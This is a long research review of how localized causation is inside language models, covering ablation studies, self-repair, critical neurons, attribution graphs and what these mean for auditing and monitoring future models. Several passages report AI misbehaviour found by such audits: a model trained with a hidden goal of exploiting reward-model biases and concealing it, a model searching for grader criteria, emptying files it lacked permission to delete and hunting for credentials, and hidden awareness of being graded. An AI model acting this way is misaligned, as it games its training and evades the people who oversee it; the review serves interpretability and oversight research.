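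The choice of facts matters about as much as the choice of model family. Pythia-6.9B loses 80% of its accuracy after 4 head ablations when tested on the 357 facts it knows, but it takes 93 to cause the same loss on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models know. Those shared facts are presumably common, since even a tiny model has learned them, and the larger model may have several ways to retrieve them. For Pythia-160M, the count is 135 of the model's 144 heads, which is too many to be much of a circuit.

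One ablation in a Qwen model disrupts several heads, which could explain much of the difference between the families. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of vectors, so six ablations of different sets would disrupt 42 heads, compared with 28 for induction in Pythia-6.9B. On the name task, a single ablation in a Qwen model disrupts six or seven heads, while the Pythia models fail after losing two to five heads. Measured in heads rather than ablations, Qwen's circuits are no smaller than Pythia's on either task. A gap remains only on factual recall, and even there Pythia-6.9B is an exception on the facts it can recall.

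The factual recall result has a different problem, which is that the ablation might disrupt the two larger Qwen models' processing of any text. In both models, the most important head is in layer 0, the first layer, and removing that layer's attention cuts accuracy by 97% and 93%. Attention in layer 0 can only work with the tokens themselves, and every later layer depends on its output. The most important head for the name task is also in layer 0 in both models, which would be a strange coincidence if each task had its own circuit.

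As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from a middle layer and found no harm, which shows that the model can do the name task without some of its heads. Showing that the layer-0 head belongs to a circuit for facts would require ablating that head and checking that the model can still predict unrelated text. Venkatesh also treats the importance of the same Qwen heads for easy and hard facts as a sign of stability, but a head that the model needs for everything would also matter for both.

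The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen model. The results table gives one ablation for factual recall, while the text gives eight. The paper's claim that factual recall abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends on the higher number. If the table is right, all three models have one bottleneck, and only its location changes (from layer 4 to layer 0).

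Finally, the families differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as attention. The prompts also differed, since the Qwen models answered factual questions while the Pythia models completed ordinary sentences. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these factors would take matched models trained with and without shared vectors. One way to get such a pair without training both models from scratch would be to take a model with ordinary heads, merge the vectors in one copy, and train both copies further on the same data. Until someone does this, the study gives a good reason to record a model's attention design when comparing circuits, but little reason to expect that sharing makes causation more localized.

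### More features and a late hub

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses features as the unit of analysis and finds that computation is more spread out in larger models. It studies a system that gives a chatbot a long-term memory, in which the same model performs three operations in separate runs: it extracts facts from a conversation (*write*), decides whether to add, change or delete a stored fact (*manage*), and answers questions from the store (*read*).

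They traced each operation in four Qwen-3 models using *transcoders*, which replace each feed-forward layer with a large dictionary of sparse features. They then removed the features that appeared most often in an operation's circuits, and measured how much more this lowered the probability of the model's own output than removing random features from the same layers did. The table gives this difference for the writing operation. The last column compares the largest effect in each row with the effect of removing ten features.

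| | 5 features | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Share reached with 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 96% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 63% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 82% |

The 4B model is the most localized in the family, and ten features have nearly the full effect there. The larger models need more, and Mao and colleagues conclude that computation spreads over more features as models grow. The trend isn't smooth, because the 14B model is more concentrated than the 8B model. In the 0.6B model, removing the top ten features for writing or reading had no detectable effect, and the features were scattered over ten layers.

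The result also doesn't quite show that each output has more causes. Mao and colleagues selected features that recurred across many conversations. If a larger model has more specialized features, it might use one set for a trip to Hawaii and another for a new car. A fixed list of ten would then miss many of the relevant features, even if each conversation depended on only a few. Picking the best ten features separately for each conversation could check this. The transcoders could also affect the result. They have 163,840 features per layer for all four models, and a dictionary of that size may describe a small model better than a large one.

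The larger models do have another kind of bottleneck. In models with 4B or more parameters, writing and reading both pass through a cluster of features in the last few layers, which Mao and colleagues call a *hub*. In the 8B model, the hub appears in 45 of 60 held-out circuits, and ablating it while the model is reading lowers the answer's probability about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature from the same layer. Gemma-3 4B has a similar hub.

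Copying the hub's activations from one 8B run into an unrelated one changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases when both runs were doing the same operation, but the model never switched to the other run's answer. The hub therefore seems to carry information about the context that later steps need to produce an answer. An auditor could easily find the hub in models of several sizes, but would still have to trace the many features that feed it to learn why the model stored a particular fact.

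Mao and colleagues used the circuits to diagnose memory failures rather than control them, because amplifying the features for writing and reading proved fragile. Using the features active in each run, they identified which of the three operations had caused a failure with 76.2% accuracy. A language model that read the transcripts reached 73.1%.

### Self-repair without dropout

The researchers who first described the backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that dropout had produced them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with the Chinchilla design that DeepMind had trained without dropout or any method that skips layers at random.

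They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, and measured how the direct effect of each later layer changed. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this compensation the *Hydra effect*. For ablations in the middle layers, the changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

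Only part of that 70% comes from attention layers taking over. The rest comes from late feed-forward layers that suppress the leading answer less after the ablation, much as copy-suppression heads do. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a simple case in which one component adds x to the answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x, although nothing has taken over the first component's role. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from this reduced suppression.

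Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They also found that normalization causes some of it, with no learned response at all. An ablation usually makes the residual stream a little smaller, so dividing by its new size S′ instead of the original S amplifies everything that remains. The change in the score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

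For example, suppose the right token has a score of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 (0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31) instead of 0.5, so normalization alone offsets 38% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this a rough figure.

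Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens, from almost nothing to more than the model had lost. A few neurons in the feed-forward layers often did much of the repair, but different neurons did it on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair for more than 16% of the tokens on which one particular head was repaired most. An auditor therefore can't compile a fixed list of repair neurons and disable them.

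McGrath and colleagues conjecture that models trained without dropout have backups because training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation in which backups have no protective purpose. Many heads may be able to do the same task, each acting only if it has not already been done. Later heads would detect that an earlier head had copied "Mary" and do nothing, but if the earlier head were removed, a later one would copy the name instead.

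Two of their experiments support this. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backups started copying names. When they fed the output of some heads back into those heads' own input, the heads contributed less. But previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't cover every component.

McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout, so developers didn't eliminate it when they stopped using dropout. They say that they disproved the dropout explanation, but they had no matching model trained with dropout, so the prediction that a model trained without dropout has fewer backups is still open. An auditor of a current model should expect ablating a single component to understate how much it contributes.

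### Separating backups from other repair

Conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the main heads are removed, helps separate real backups from the effect of normalization. Gong and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment with the normalization frozen at its values from the intact model. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the growth of other heads mostly disappeared. The method's score for telling backup heads from the others rose from 0.94 to 0.98. GPT-2 therefore has components that take over when the main heads are removed, and they aren't an artifact of rescaling.

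The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal changed the output about as much as removing the main heads. When they removed these sets instead, the method scored 0.40 at finding the backups, slightly worse than chance. An auditor therefore has to know the main components before using the method to look for their backups.

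The evidence outside the name task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of repair in twelve other cases. The two agreed in direction in eleven, but the average agreement was weak (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). They also used the method to complete induction circuits in eight models other than GPT-2. The heads it selected beat random heads in all eight, but beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five. GPT-2 may have unusually clear backups because of dropout, or the name task may be a favorable case.

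### Layers that cancel each other

Dropout might even suppress one source of measured self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposite to the one the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger.

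Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution up and down. The second layer's opposition grew when they doubled the contribution and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer sometimes pushed in the direction the first layer would have. In many of the first layer's strongest directions, the second layer canceled a change almost one for one, but in others it reinforced the change by about half. The researchers suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

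In an ablation study, a proposal that one layer makes and a later layer erases looks like perfect self-repair. Removing the first of these layers also removes the erasure, so the score doesn't change, even though the model has no backup and the proposal never affected the answer.

The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both designs include dropout after the attention and feed-forward blocks. Dropout could plausibly discourage the pattern because it makes erasure incomplete. With a dropout rate of 0.1, a random tenth of the erasing layer's output would be lost, so a tenth of the rejected proposal would stay in the stream as noise.

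The evidence for this is thin. The two families without the pattern are the two with dropout in their designs, and a random pair out of the seven would match them one time in 21. But other differences between the families might fit just as well, and a design can include dropout blocks even if the developer sets the rate to zero during training. If the connection is real, ending dropout has had two opposite effects on ablation studies. Models would have fewer components with true backups but more whose contributions the next layer erases, and ablating a single component of either kind would show a small effect.

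### Parts that the whole model needs

Causation in some models appears to be extremely localized. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing a single weight, which they called a *super weight*, could ruin a language model's performance. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, setting to zero the one to six weights that the original study had identified in each. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000, and removing one from Mistral-7B made its perplexity infinite.

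Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they searched those models differently, taking the largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce sudden spikes in activation. The null results show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but these models may still have super weights.

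Another study makes the null results look even less conclusive. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons in 21 models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the five in which removing the largest weights did nothing. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct broke down after they removed 11 neurons, so it has critical parts, although it may have no single critical weight.

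The number of critical neurons varied from 3 to 45 and had no clear relationship with model size, as the results for Qwen2.5 show.

| Model size | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| 1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| 3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| 7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| 14B | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

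The 72B model scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, after its three critical neurons were removed. Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, not in the 72B model as the paper's summary states. Most of the critical neurons are in the part of a feed-forward block that writes back to the residual stream, so they seem to be coordinates of the block's output rather than neurons in the sense used so far.

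Mixture-of-experts models can also fail when a few components are removed. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su and colleagues reported that Qwen3-30B-A3B produced repetitive, uninformative text after they removed three of its 6,144 experts.

The critical neurons are also redundant, at least in the two small models where Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four they had found. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons removed.

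| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The models still work reasonably well as long as any one of the four neurons remains. This looks like overdetermination, with the neurons serving as backups for one another in the most critical part of the network. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Qin and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperating, each depending on the others, but if that were so, removing one would disable the rest.

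### Why critical parts don't localize a behavior

An auditor can't learn why a model lies to users by removing the three critical neurons, because that stops the model from doing arithmetic or finishing a sentence as well as from lying. The neurons pass the but-for test for every output the model produces, so they can't explain why it produced one output instead of another. A behavior is localized to a component only if the component affects that behavior much more than it affects everything else.

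Some ablation methods can filter out such parts. Subramanian and colleagues found that nine weights in OLMo-1B caused the largest activation spikes on each of 1,000 text samples. If a component does nearly the same thing on every input, replacing its activation with the one from a similar prompt changes very little. Activation patching between "The manager" and "The managers" would show little effect from such a component, while setting it to zero would make it seem like the most important component in the model. The same comparison could show whether the layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5 carry information about particular facts. If they do, patching from a prompt about another country should do nearly as much damage as removing them.

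Critical weights also seem to be poor targets for training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

Developers may be removing some of these parts as a side effect of stabilizing training. A super weight works by multiplying a huge activation, and DeepSeek-V4's clamp limits activations in the expert layers to about 100. Without the clamp, a neuron with an activation of 2,000 that writes to one coordinate of the stream through a weight of 0.8 adds 1,600 to that coordinate. With the clamp, it can add at most about 80. Once a value reaches the limit, its gradient is also zero, so training stops pushing it further.

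Even with the clamp, the stream could have a critical coordinate, because 20 neurons at the limit could together write the same 1,600. The model would then depend on 20 neurons instead of one. Ablating neurons one at a time would make causation in V4 look more diffuse than in an older model, even though the circuits for particular behaviors had not changed. Someone could test this by running Qin and colleagues' search on V4's open weights.

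### Differences that released models can't separate

Even models released as a matched set differ in more than size. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so Pythia-160M saw roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and Pythia-6.9B saw 43. Frontier developers have instead increased data along with size. If longer training adds redundancy, as *The Kinetics of Training* found, comparing finished Pythia models understates how much redundancy a larger model would have if it trained on as many tokens per parameter as a smaller one.

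The saved checkpoints partly solve this problem. Pythia-1.4B reached 43 tokens per parameter after about 60 billion tokens, so researchers could compare that checkpoint with the finished 6.9B model. This works less well for the smallest models. Pythia-160M reached the same ratio after about 7 billion tokens, when the heads that copy names were only starting to form.

Comparisons between families have the opposite problem, because too many things change at once. The trends in this forecast include dropout, size, training length, attention design, sparse routing and number format. Patrawala and colleagues studied seven families, which is too few to separate the effects of six factors, especially since developers tend to change several of them together. A newer model usually has no dropout, more training data and shared attention vectors.

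The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. Researchers can compare a small model with a large one only on tasks both can do, so they choose simple ones such as completing "The capital of France is". Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might show different trends. Auditors care most about behaviors such as planning a deception over many steps. The small models can't do this, so they have no circuit to compare with the large model's, which could be any size.

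## What each trend predicts for circuit audits of future models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their papers show in detail what a circuit audit of a commercial model involves. A year later, the company's safety report on a far more capable model relied on simpler methods, most of which read or change one direction in the model's activations at a time. Diffuse causation is a serious obstacle to tracing circuits, but it may matter much less for monitoring a direction.

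### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one output token on one prompt:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large dictionary of sparse features that imitates the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes the error of the imitation plus a penalty on active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features.
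2. They build a *replacement model* for one prompt by substituting the features for the feed-forward layers. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at their values from the original run. *Error nodes* supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the output matches the original exactly.
3. With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, errors and earlier features. A feature's contribution is its activation times the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.2, the arrow between them has a weight of 1.
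4. They prune the graph. They take the absolute weights of the arrows into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, gives the total strength of all the paths between any two nodes. They discard nodes with little influence on the output.
5. They group the remaining features by meaning and test the graph on the real model. If it shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features.

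The last step is essential because the replacement model could reach the same output as the real model through different computations. In an 18-layer test model, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the replacement model and the real one. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers, so an auditor should trust a short chain of causes more than a long one.

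About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The table shows how pruning changed the graph for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The last column shows what share of the inputs to important nodes the graph still accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
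| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

Raising the share from 58% to 87% takes almost nine times as many nodes. On this prompt, a few dozen features account for most of the computation the method can detect and many weaker ones account for much of the rest, so whether the computation counts as localized depends on the threshold used.

### What tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" directly. They found several parallel routes like these on almost every prompt.

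They also traced an audit target, a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data described biases in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit these biases and conceal this. One feature represented the biases and was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a chat, but on only one of them without that format. Five other features seemed related.

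Suppressing these features changed the behaviors that the biases encouraged:

- The model liked to follow a poem with a second poem about the task. The probability that it would start one fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a question about law schools, 42% of its continuations advised the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1, and 56% encouraged voting. These fell to 6% and 0%.
- Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "chocolate". Afterwards it answered "vegetables".

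The third result is the most relevant to diffuse causation. The bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate", and several stronger pathways, involving features for herbs and other recipe ingredients, did not depend on them. Suppressing the weak pathway still changed the answer. An auditor can sometimes stop an output that was already close to changing without finding most of its causes, which is a reason to be careful about inferring localization from a successful intervention.

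Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased sample. Ameisen and colleagues explain several of the failures:

- Freezing attention means that the graph can't show why the model looked at a particular token. For a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and the next "Aunt" needs completing, it shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". This is induction, one of the standard tasks in the ablation studies.
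- Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and it was impossible to trace why the model refused.
- The graph contains only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. If it invents an answer because those features are off, the cause is missing from the graph unless the researcher knows to add it.

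Transcoder size could also distort comparisons between models. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some of the contexts. The features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew. If auditors train larger transcoders for larger models, they may therefore find more features behind a behavior and less overlap between prompts, even if the models are no more diffuse.

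### Internal analysis in 2026 system cards

A *system card* is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals, but it doesn't list attribution graphs among its methods. The main tool is a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers also contrasted the model's activations on different texts to find directions that represent emotions and personality traits. They sometimes used gradients to estimate which features had caused an output. This is the closest the section comes to tracing a circuit, but it doesn't map the steps between the features and the output.

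The researchers used the features to monitor training:

1. They chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested.
2. They sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the team removed groups where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading fiction.
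5. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one transcript, the model searched a file system for the criteria that graders would use while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it considered this.

Anthropic also tested causes by *steering*, or adding a direction to the residual stream as the model runs. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials. Steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common because the model no longer considered it, but steering towards the feature also made it less common because the model refused more often. The feature clearly affects the behavior, but an auditor can't assume that strengthening the feature will increase the behavior.

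Later cards seem to continue in this direction. Anthropic repeated the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness almost never appeared in the model's text, so only internal analysis revealed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on the model's internals.

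Practical reasons probably explain much of the preference for single directions. An attribution graph covers one output token, whereas an agent's transcript can contain many thousands. Anthropic also says that trained researchers still have to interpret the results of both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. The company now also trains models to describe activations in ordinary text, but the Mythos Preview card warns that these descriptions can contain invented details and calls the technique non-mechanistic. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduces Anthropic software that outside researchers can still use to trace circuits in popular open-weight models. The cards, however, are evidence about monitoring, not about circuit size.

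### The cost of searching for causes

An auditor of a mixture-of-experts model might start by ablating whole experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts and runs 1,472 of them on each token, 16 in each of 92 layers. The table shows how many ablations it would take to test every expert, every pair and every group of three.

| | All routed experts | Experts that run on one token |
| --- | --- | --- |
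| One at a time | 82,432 | 1,472 |
| Every pair | 3.4 billion | 1.1 million |
| Every group of three | 93 trillion | 530 million |

Each ablation requires another run of the model. A run takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token prompt. Testing every pair on just one prompt would take 7 × 10²³ operations. That is about 7% of the computation for pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token.

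Using the second column takes less work but usually leaves out some causes, such as experts that ran on earlier tokens. An idle expert can also be a backup. If the auditor blocks one of the top 16 experts before the router chooses, the 17th-ranked expert runs instead.

Testing experts one at a time is affordable, but it fails when an output is overdetermined. Suppose two experts each send a signal of 1 to a later component that makes the model refuse, and the component's output can't rise above 1:

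refusal = min(1, A + B)

With A = B = 1, removing either expert leaves the refusal at 1. The auditor would run all 82,432 tests and find no cause. With three such experts, testing every pair would also find no cause.

**Gradients.** An auditor can estimate the effect of ablating each component by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. Estimating this for every component takes one forward and one backward pass in total, roughly as much compute as three ordinary runs. Lasy and colleagues used an approximation of ablation effects to choose the features that best explain each expert's routing. But in the refusal example, both gradients are zero, because a small change in A or B doesn't bring the total below 1.

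*Integrated gradients*, a standard remedy, averages the gradient while scaling all the signals up from zero. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each expert gets a score of 0.5. With 20 steps, this takes about as much compute as 60 runs. It still gives a score of zero to a backup that is inactive in the intact model. Finding such a backup requires removing the main component first, as in conditional co-ablation.

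Binary search can find both experts in the refusal example by removing experts in groups. The auditor puts all the experts in a fixed order and removes the first half, then removes more if the model still refuses and fewer if it doesn't. After 17 tests, this locates the expert whose removal stops the refusal, which is one of the two. The auditor keeps that expert removed, restores all the others, and repeats the search to find the second. The two searches take 34 tests in total, instead of 3.4 billion.

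Removing 40,000 experts would destroy the model, so the auditor should replace their outputs with those from a similar prompt that the model doesn't refuse. The search assumes that removing more experts never brings the refusal back. But removing a component that suppresses the refusal can bring it back, and the search may then stop at the wrong expert.

The default feature graph for the acronym prompt had 55 nodes, which form 1,485 pairs, so an auditor could test them all. Most of the work comes earlier, in training the transcoder, and the auditor would miss any mechanism the transcoder fails to capture. To keep the arrows additive in DeepSeek-V4 or K3, a researcher would also have to freeze the weights that mix the residual stream, and the graph would then not explain how the model sets those weights.

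Overdetermination makes an exhaustive search over components infeasible, but a guided search may still be feasible. Doubling the number of experts roughly quadruples the number of pairs an exhaustive search must test, but adds only one step to each binary search in a guided one.

### Predictions for each trend

The table gives a prediction for each trend. "Transfer" refers to whether an audit of one version of a model holds for the version that people use.

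| Trend | Ablating one component | Tracing features | Transfer | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout | Larger effects than in a matched model with dropout, but self-repair remains | Little change | No effect | Moderate, mostly from small networks |
| Heavily repeated data | Smaller effects if dropout returns | Less affected than ablation | Later checkpoints may have more backups | Weak |
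| More experts | No effect for idle experts, mixed effects for active ones | Works on one token, but the experts behind a feature vary | Lists of experts transfer poorly | Moderate for neurons, weak for circuits |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Larger effects | Steps merge or disappear | Poor | Moderate, but confounded with size |
| Distillation at the same size | Little change | Mostly the same features, perhaps with different effects | Uncertain | Weak |
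| 4-bit weights | Little change | Strong features survive better than weak ones | Good for circuits of strong features | Moderate for rounding after training, very weak during it |

Developers stopped using dropout years ago, so the first prediction mainly implies that auditors shouldn't use GPT-2 to estimate how many backup heads a current model has. Dropout doesn't affect transfer because it is always off after training. The prediction would be wrong if two language models that differed only in dropout had equally large circuits and equally many backup heads at equal loss.

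The prediction that single ablations will do less harm in models trained on repeated data applies only if developers run short of fresh text and bring back dropout. Duplicate neurons with the same output may appear as one feature in a transcoder, so duplication should affect feature tracing less than neuron ablation. Researchers could test the prediction by training one model on fresh text and another on 40 passes over a smaller corpus, with dropout tuned for each. The prediction would be wrong if the models had the same loss and single ablations did as much harm in the second as in the first. It would also fail in practice if developers relied on stronger weight decay instead of dropout, since weight decay in theory has little effect on duplication.

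With more experts, an auditor should get clearer results from neurons or features than from whole experts, which often combine unrelated features. Explaining why an expert runs is also hard. Lasy and colleagues found that they generally predicted routing less accurately when they kept fewer features active per token, and that the text routed to each expert had roughly the same mix of sources as the whole corpus. They conclude that routing depends on many features jointly. If so, the choice of expert has diffuse causes even though only a few experts run.

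An audit that names particular experts is also fragile because a small change to the weights can swap the 16th- and 17th-ranked experts if their scores are nearly equal. Since both scores are low, the swap may hardly affect the output, but it will change the list of active experts. The case for using neurons would fail if a dense model and an MoE trained on the same data, with similar loss, needed equally large circuits of neurons for the same behavior.

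Distilling a model into a smaller student changes its circuits enough that an auditor should start again, even if the change comes from the student's size rather than from its teacher. If a model of the same size trained without a teacher showed ablation effects as large as the student's, the teacher would not be the cause.

Distillation between models of equal size seems to leave most features in place, judging from one small model. But the causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, which made it hard for Anthropic's researchers to attribute changes in behavior to features becoming more or less active. If merging specialists also changes features' effects, an auditor could find the familiar features in the merged model and be wrong about what they do. The audit would transfer if ablating those features had the same effects before and after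 the merge. The timing of an audit also matters, since Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview analyses on several early versions and cautions that they may not fully represent the final one.

An auditor can partly predict which findings will survive quantization. Duan found that rounding can damage features even while a model's predictions improve, and trained a simple classifier to predict which features would survive at 6 bits. The classifier used four statistics from the original model, such as how often a feature fires and its highest activation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.92 for Pythia-70M. Removing small weights instead of rounding damaged largely the same features, which suggests that some features are fragile under compression in general. An auditor could run a similar classifier on every feature in a traced circuit before trusting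 that circuit in a compressed model.

This prediction would fail if strong features kept their activation patterns after rounding but had different effects on the output. That is possible, since Duan cites an earlier pruning study in which a feature's survival didn't necessarily predict its causal importance. For K3, auditors can avoid the problem by tracing circuits in the 4-bit weights that Moonshot AI releases.

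### Whether audits need localized causes

An auditor who wants to disable a behavior, or to show that a model doesn't have it, has to account for every pathway that could produce it. If ten pathways can each make a model conceal a mistake, the model can still do so after eight are removed. The pathways are harder to find when causation is diffuse, and overdetermination makes it harder to tell how many remain. People who think audits need localized causes usually have these goals in mind.

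Monitoring requires only a signal that is present when the behavior occurs and mostly absent otherwise. Thousands of neurons may contribute to a "strategic manipulation" feature, and many later components may respond to it, but an auditor can read its activation without tracing any of them. The feature doesn't have to cause the behavior. If a model represents its own action as deceptive, an auditor can use that representation to detect the deception, even if removing the feature would leave the action unchanged.

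This is a strong argument for monitoring, and the flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview show that it can work in practice. But reviewing only flagged transcripts doesn't reveal how many bad ones the monitor missed. False alarms also add up as more features are monitored. If a monitor flags the top 1% of ordinary transcripts for each of 100 independent features, it will flag 63% of them at least once, so it's important to have a process for filtering out harmless cases.

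A real signal can also be useless as an alarm. In the model with the hidden goal, the bias feature was active in every chat, so a monitor based on it would have flagged even those where the model did nothing wrong. The feature was valuable because it revealed something about the model as a whole, but the researchers needed a graph and interventions to learn when it affected the answers.

Monitoring also depends on the representation staying the same. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitor had found, but says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. That was sensible, since training a model to suppress a feature could teach it to represent the concept elsewhere instead of changing its behavior. Even without that signal, a monitor needs to be checked again after further training, especially if a feature's effects can change.

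A middle position is that the causes of a behavior can be diffuse among neurons and still pass through one direction that an auditor can suppress. Language models could have many such bottlenecks, in which case an audit would need localization only at the bottleneck. As the chocolate example shows, one successful intervention doesn't prove that the auditor has found one. A better test would suppress the direction on many prompts, including some where the behavior is otherwise very likely, and check whether the behavior still stops.

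### Whether the easy circuits are the important ones

Published circuits may make causation look more localized than it is, because localized circuits are easier to find. Suppose half of all behaviors are localized and half are diffuse, and that tracing succeeds on 45% of the localized ones and 5% of the diffuse ones. Tracing would then succeed on a quarter of behaviors overall, the share Lindsey and colleagues report for their prompts, but 90% of the successes would be localized. This invented example shows only that most published circuits could be localized even if half of all behaviors were diffuse.

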